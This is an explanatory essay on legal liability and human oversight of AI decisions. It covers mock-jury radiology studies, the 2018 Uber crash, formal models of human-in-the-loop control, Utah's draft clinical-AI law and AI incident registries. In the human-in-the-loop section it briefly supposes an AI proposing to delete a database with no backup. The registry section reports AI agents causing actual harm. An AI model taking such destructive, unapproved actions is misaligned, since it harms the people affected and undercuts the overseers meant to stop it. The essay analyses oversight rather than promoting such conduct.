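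Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 percent of participants thought a radiologist fell short of the duty of care by reading a scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The figure fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag.

Hospitals could respond by having radiologists commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. That may be good practice, but the experiment doesn't show that it protects patients, because in both versions the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same injury. It also doesn't show that the order of reading matters to jurors, since they may have given the radiologist credit just for looking twice.

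### How much pressure this puts on doctors

A simple model shows how such verdicts could affect a doctor who is deciding whether to overrule a flag. Let p be her own estimate of the chance that the bleed is real, v the chance that a jury would side with the patient if she missed it, D her loss if it did, and F her loss from accepting a false alarm. Overruling the AI is the safer choice for her when

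p·v·D < (1 − p)·F

Suppose D is 100 and F is 5, and every missed bleed leads to a trial. With v at 56.3 percent, she is better off accepting that there is a bleed once she thinks the chance is above 8.2 percent. With v at 72.9 percent, the figure when the AI has flagged the scan, the threshold drops to 6.4 percent. If the jury will also hear about the false alarms, the threshold rises to 9.3 percent.

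In this model the pressure is modest. But doctors don't calculate their legal risk this way, and some may fear a lawsuit far more than the odds justify. The pressure also applies to many decisions. In MASAI, radiologists dismissed more than half of the scans that the AI rated most suspicious. In an American hospital, each dismissal would leave a record that the patient's lawyer could use if she turned out to have cancer.

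Deferring to the AI more often sometimes helps patients. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected correct advice more often than they stopped errors, so some of them would have done better by agreeing more. But a radiologist who accepts a false bleed alarm may deny a stroke patient the drug that would have saved part of the brain. Legal pressure to agree with the AI lowers the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and catching those errors is their main job under the orange rule.

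### What mock juries cannot show

*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) explains that researchers use invented cases because most malpractice claims settle out of court and stay out of the public record, and the rest can take years. Reading a short description is different from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other before they vote, so the percentages are poor predictions of how often radiologists would lose.

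The differences between versions are more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned people at random. They could matter even for cases that never reach a jury, since lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do. But the experiments don't show how many injured patients would sue, how much they would receive, or whether any doctor would change her decisions as a result. In every version the radiologist had missed something, so the experiments didn't test how jurors would treat a radiologist who harmed a patient by accepting a false alarm. The size of F depends on this.

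### Blame without control

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a failure they had little control over. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a human operator takes the blame for a failure, however, this can protect the technology and its maker.

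The standard example is a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, set out the timing from the official investigation:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the pedestrian but then misclassifies them, for example as a vehicle or a bicycle |
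| 1.5 seconds | The software first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 seconds | The software warns the driver |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver takes the wheel |

Uber's self-driving car warned its driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about enough time to react but not to make a decision. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the driver to do. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way, but the settlement makes that a slight overstatement.

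The driver was partly to blame. According to Htin, the driver was streaming a television show, and someone watching the road might have seen the pedestrian in time to brake. But Uber had given one person a task that people do badly, and its software gave the driver almost no help when it failed.

This driver was on the loop. An orange use should give the person more control, because nothing happens until she approves it. She loses that advantage if she has no realistic way to judge the recommendation. Htin describes social workers who use risk scores as trapped either way. If they overrule the score and a child dies, they take the blame for ignoring the data, and if they follow a biased score, they take the blame for the bias.

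American negligence law has a test that could protect such people. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge, someone is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. With the figures from the earlier cost calculation, an AI that is wrong in 2 percent of cases and can cause a loss of 100,000 gives P × L = 2,000, so skipping a review that costs 20 looks plainly negligent. But a review prevents only the errors that the reviewer can catch. If she would catch 5 percent of them, it prevents an average loss of 100, and if the AI relies on patterns that no human eye can see, it may prevent nothing. Htin argues that in such a case the burden of checking effectively approaches infinity. A court that applied the formula this way would not blame the doctor, although jurors who already know how the case ended may find the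 error obvious.

### A formal account of the human's part

Chiodo and colleagues use computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, to distinguish types of human involvement. They model the system as a machine that can pause and ask a person a question. A question is "real" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and stopping the machine doesn't count as an answer. The number of real questions determines the type of involvement. The last column of the table is an interpretation that applies these types to cases from earlier sections.

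| Type | Real questions | Example with a route planner | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route | A yes-or-no prompt from a coding agent |
| Endpoint action | One, at the very end | The driver picks one of several routes | An operator picks a switching plan for the Dutch grid |
| Involved interaction | More than one | The driver helps to shape the route from the start | A doctor works through a diagnosis with a language model |

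Twenty yes-or-no questions can in principle do the same job as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ routes. But that list would have more than a million entries, and the mathematics doesn't account for how much a person can handle.

By this account, approving or refusing a finished recommendation is trivial monitoring, even though it satisfies the orange rule. The word "trivial" understates the person's role when the machine proposes to delete a database with no backup, because the person is there to stop it. Chiodo and colleagues accept that this can be a crucial safety role. But stopping the machine can also cause harm. A doctor who refuses to renew a blood thinner has made a decision about the patient, and Chiodo and colleagues' model doesn't count that refusal as a result.

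The paper also sorts failures into five categories. The Uber crash had all of them:

- the machine failed, because the software did not recognise the pedestrian;
- the workflow failed, because the warning came too late;
- the interface between person and machine failed, because the driver was able to watch a video;
- the person failed, by not paying attention;
- outside circumstances failed, because the law put the blame mainly on the employee.

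The five categories come from consultations with start-ups and from earlier research, so they don't measure how common each failure is. Only one of the five is mainly under the operator's control, so punishing the operator can fix little.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because a person who answers questions along the way can see more of how the system reached its result, but they argue that it brings an unavoidable trade-off. When a doctor approves one finished recommendation, it is clear who approved it, though the reasoning behind it may be hidden. Exchanging twenty questions and answers with the software leaves a record that explains much more about the result, but makes it hard to tell which of the doctor's or the software's answers caused an error.

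"Unavoidable" may be too strong. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator could rerun the case with one of the doctor's answers changed and see whether the result changes. This would be much less reliable with a language model whose replies vary. The orange rule also requires a person to release the final order, so it is clear who did, but the trade-off makes it harder to judge how much of the blame that person deserves.

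For such cases the paper suggests learning from British asbestos litigation. Workers who had breathed in asbestos at several firms could not prove which one had caused their cancer, so the courts made each employer pay according to its share of the exposure. If a man had worked ten years for one firm and five for each of two others, their shares would be 50, 25 and 25 percent. To do the same with AI, a court would first need a measure to replace years of exposure, and there is no obvious one.

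### Who would pay under Utah's draft law

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that doctors are seeking protection from liability for AI's mistakes. Utah's draft law on clinical AI, published in November 2026, would give them some protection. It treats systems that wait for a clinician's decision differently from those that act first.

Under the draft, a clinician who acts on an AI output that turns out to be wrong is presumed to have met the standard of care, provided the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can rebut this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself count as careless. The presumption does not cover the hospital or the developer, who remain open to claims over how they chose, configured or monitored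 the system.

This helps prevent moral crumple zones, because it ties the clinician's liability to what she could have noticed. The experiments with wrong AI advice could help courts apply it. If most radiologists follow a certain kind of wrong rating, it is harder to argue that a reasonable radiologist would have caught the error. A jury would still decide case by case, knowing that the advice was wrong.

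The presumption could also add to the pressure to agree with the AI. It helps a clinician who followed wrong advice, but Nonalgorithmic's account of the draft describes no such protection for one who rejected advice that turned out to be right. The radiologist in the experiments was in that second position, and jurors were harsher when AI had flagged the bleed. A clinician would also be legally safer when the screen shows less, because she could be faulted for missing any evidence it shows. The hospital's own liability for how it configures the system gives it a reason not to withhold evidence to protect its clinicians.

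Other parts of the draft discourage deference to AI tools. A hospital could not require staff to use an AI tool as a condition of employment. For each tool, it would also have to record who may act on the output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, and who answers legal claims.

For systems that act before a clinician reviews the case, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone else who is entitled, or in practice able, to put the system into use, change its settings, steer or limit what it does, or switch it off. The patient could recover the full amount from any one controller. If a court awarded 1,000,000 and the developer had gone bankrupt, another controller would have to pay all of it. A hospital that configures the system might count as a controller, because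 the text does not rule this out.

### Responsibility without a human decision

If Utah passes these provisions, a patient harmed by a fully automated renewal could sue a company even though no doctor had approved the renewal. Digital Diagnostics already accepts liability by contract for its eye-screening software. Making sure someone can pay damages is therefore a weak reason to require human approval, since a company can usually pay more than a doctor.

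A model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would go further and license the company itself as a provider. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new system would get a provisional licence for two years and keep it if it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state failed to decide within 90 days, the licence would be granted automatically on the company's sworn statement. Licensing can make a company answerable, but this rule would let a system be licensed without the state checking whether it is safe. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions of the bill this year and did not pass them.

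Htin would also shift more of the burden to companies. When an AI causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Hospitals and other organisations that use AI would have to design the reviewer's task around what people can do, for example by having judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. The developer can often prevent errors more cheaply than thousands of separate reviewers can, which is a good reason to make it pay. But a company can follow a standard on paper and still sell a system whose errors reviewers rarely catch.

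Parsons and Rodman want a doctor who knows the patient's circumstances and personally accepts the risk of the decision. Company liability gives the patient less of this. A company may also treat damages as a routine expense, which a doctor who could lose her licence cannot do. These are better reasons for keeping a person than the need for someone to sue, but they apply only if that person really makes the decision.

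### Why incident records give no failure rate

It would help to know how often harm follows a decision that a person approved. The largest recent collection of AI incidents, compiled for *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), was designed to record this. It contains 9,001 incidents, and the paper compares 1,901 of them with the risk disclosures that companies file with the US securities regulator. AI models labelled each incident, and one label records whether a person had approved or carried out the harmful act case by case before it took effect.

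The study does not report how many incidents fell into that group. Its published results concern disclosure. For half of the 1,901 incidents, for example, the companies disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in their next filing. The researchers have released the data, so others could count the approved acts, but that count would not distinguish a doctor who signed a denial in 1.2 seconds from one who had studied the patient's record.

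Percentages from such collections are also easy to misread. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents. A generative AI system acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those events, or 24 percent, caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this percentage reflects which records they collected, not how risky agents are in use. Adding more research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, would lower it without making any agent safer.

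Even a full count of harmful approved actions would mean little without the number of approved actions that went well. Suppose people approve 1,000,000 AI actions in a year and 100 of them do serious harm, while software takes 10,000 actions without approval and 50 of them do serious harm. Two-thirds of the harmful actions would have had human approval, although an approved action would be one-fiftieth as likely to do serious harm as an unapproved one.

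Incident records also leave out most of the reviewers' successes, because a prevented harm seldom becomes an incident report. If a pharmacist refuses a dangerous renewal, nobody is hurt and no newspaper reports it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found no sign that anyone had stopped the AI in roughly 80 percent of 1,213 incidents, but that share probably makes successful stops look rarer than they are. The records also miss failures. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the databases depend on media coverage, which favours large companies in the English-speaking world, and that the companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents in the study.

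Calculating a failure rate requires a record of every recommendation, including those that reviewers rejected and those that did no harm. Utah's renewal pilot has such a record for a few hundred cases, so the state could report how often physicians disagreed with the AI. Htin proposes that organisations report near misses as well as major failures to a central database. That would capture some of the errors that people catch, but reviewers can report only the errors they notice.
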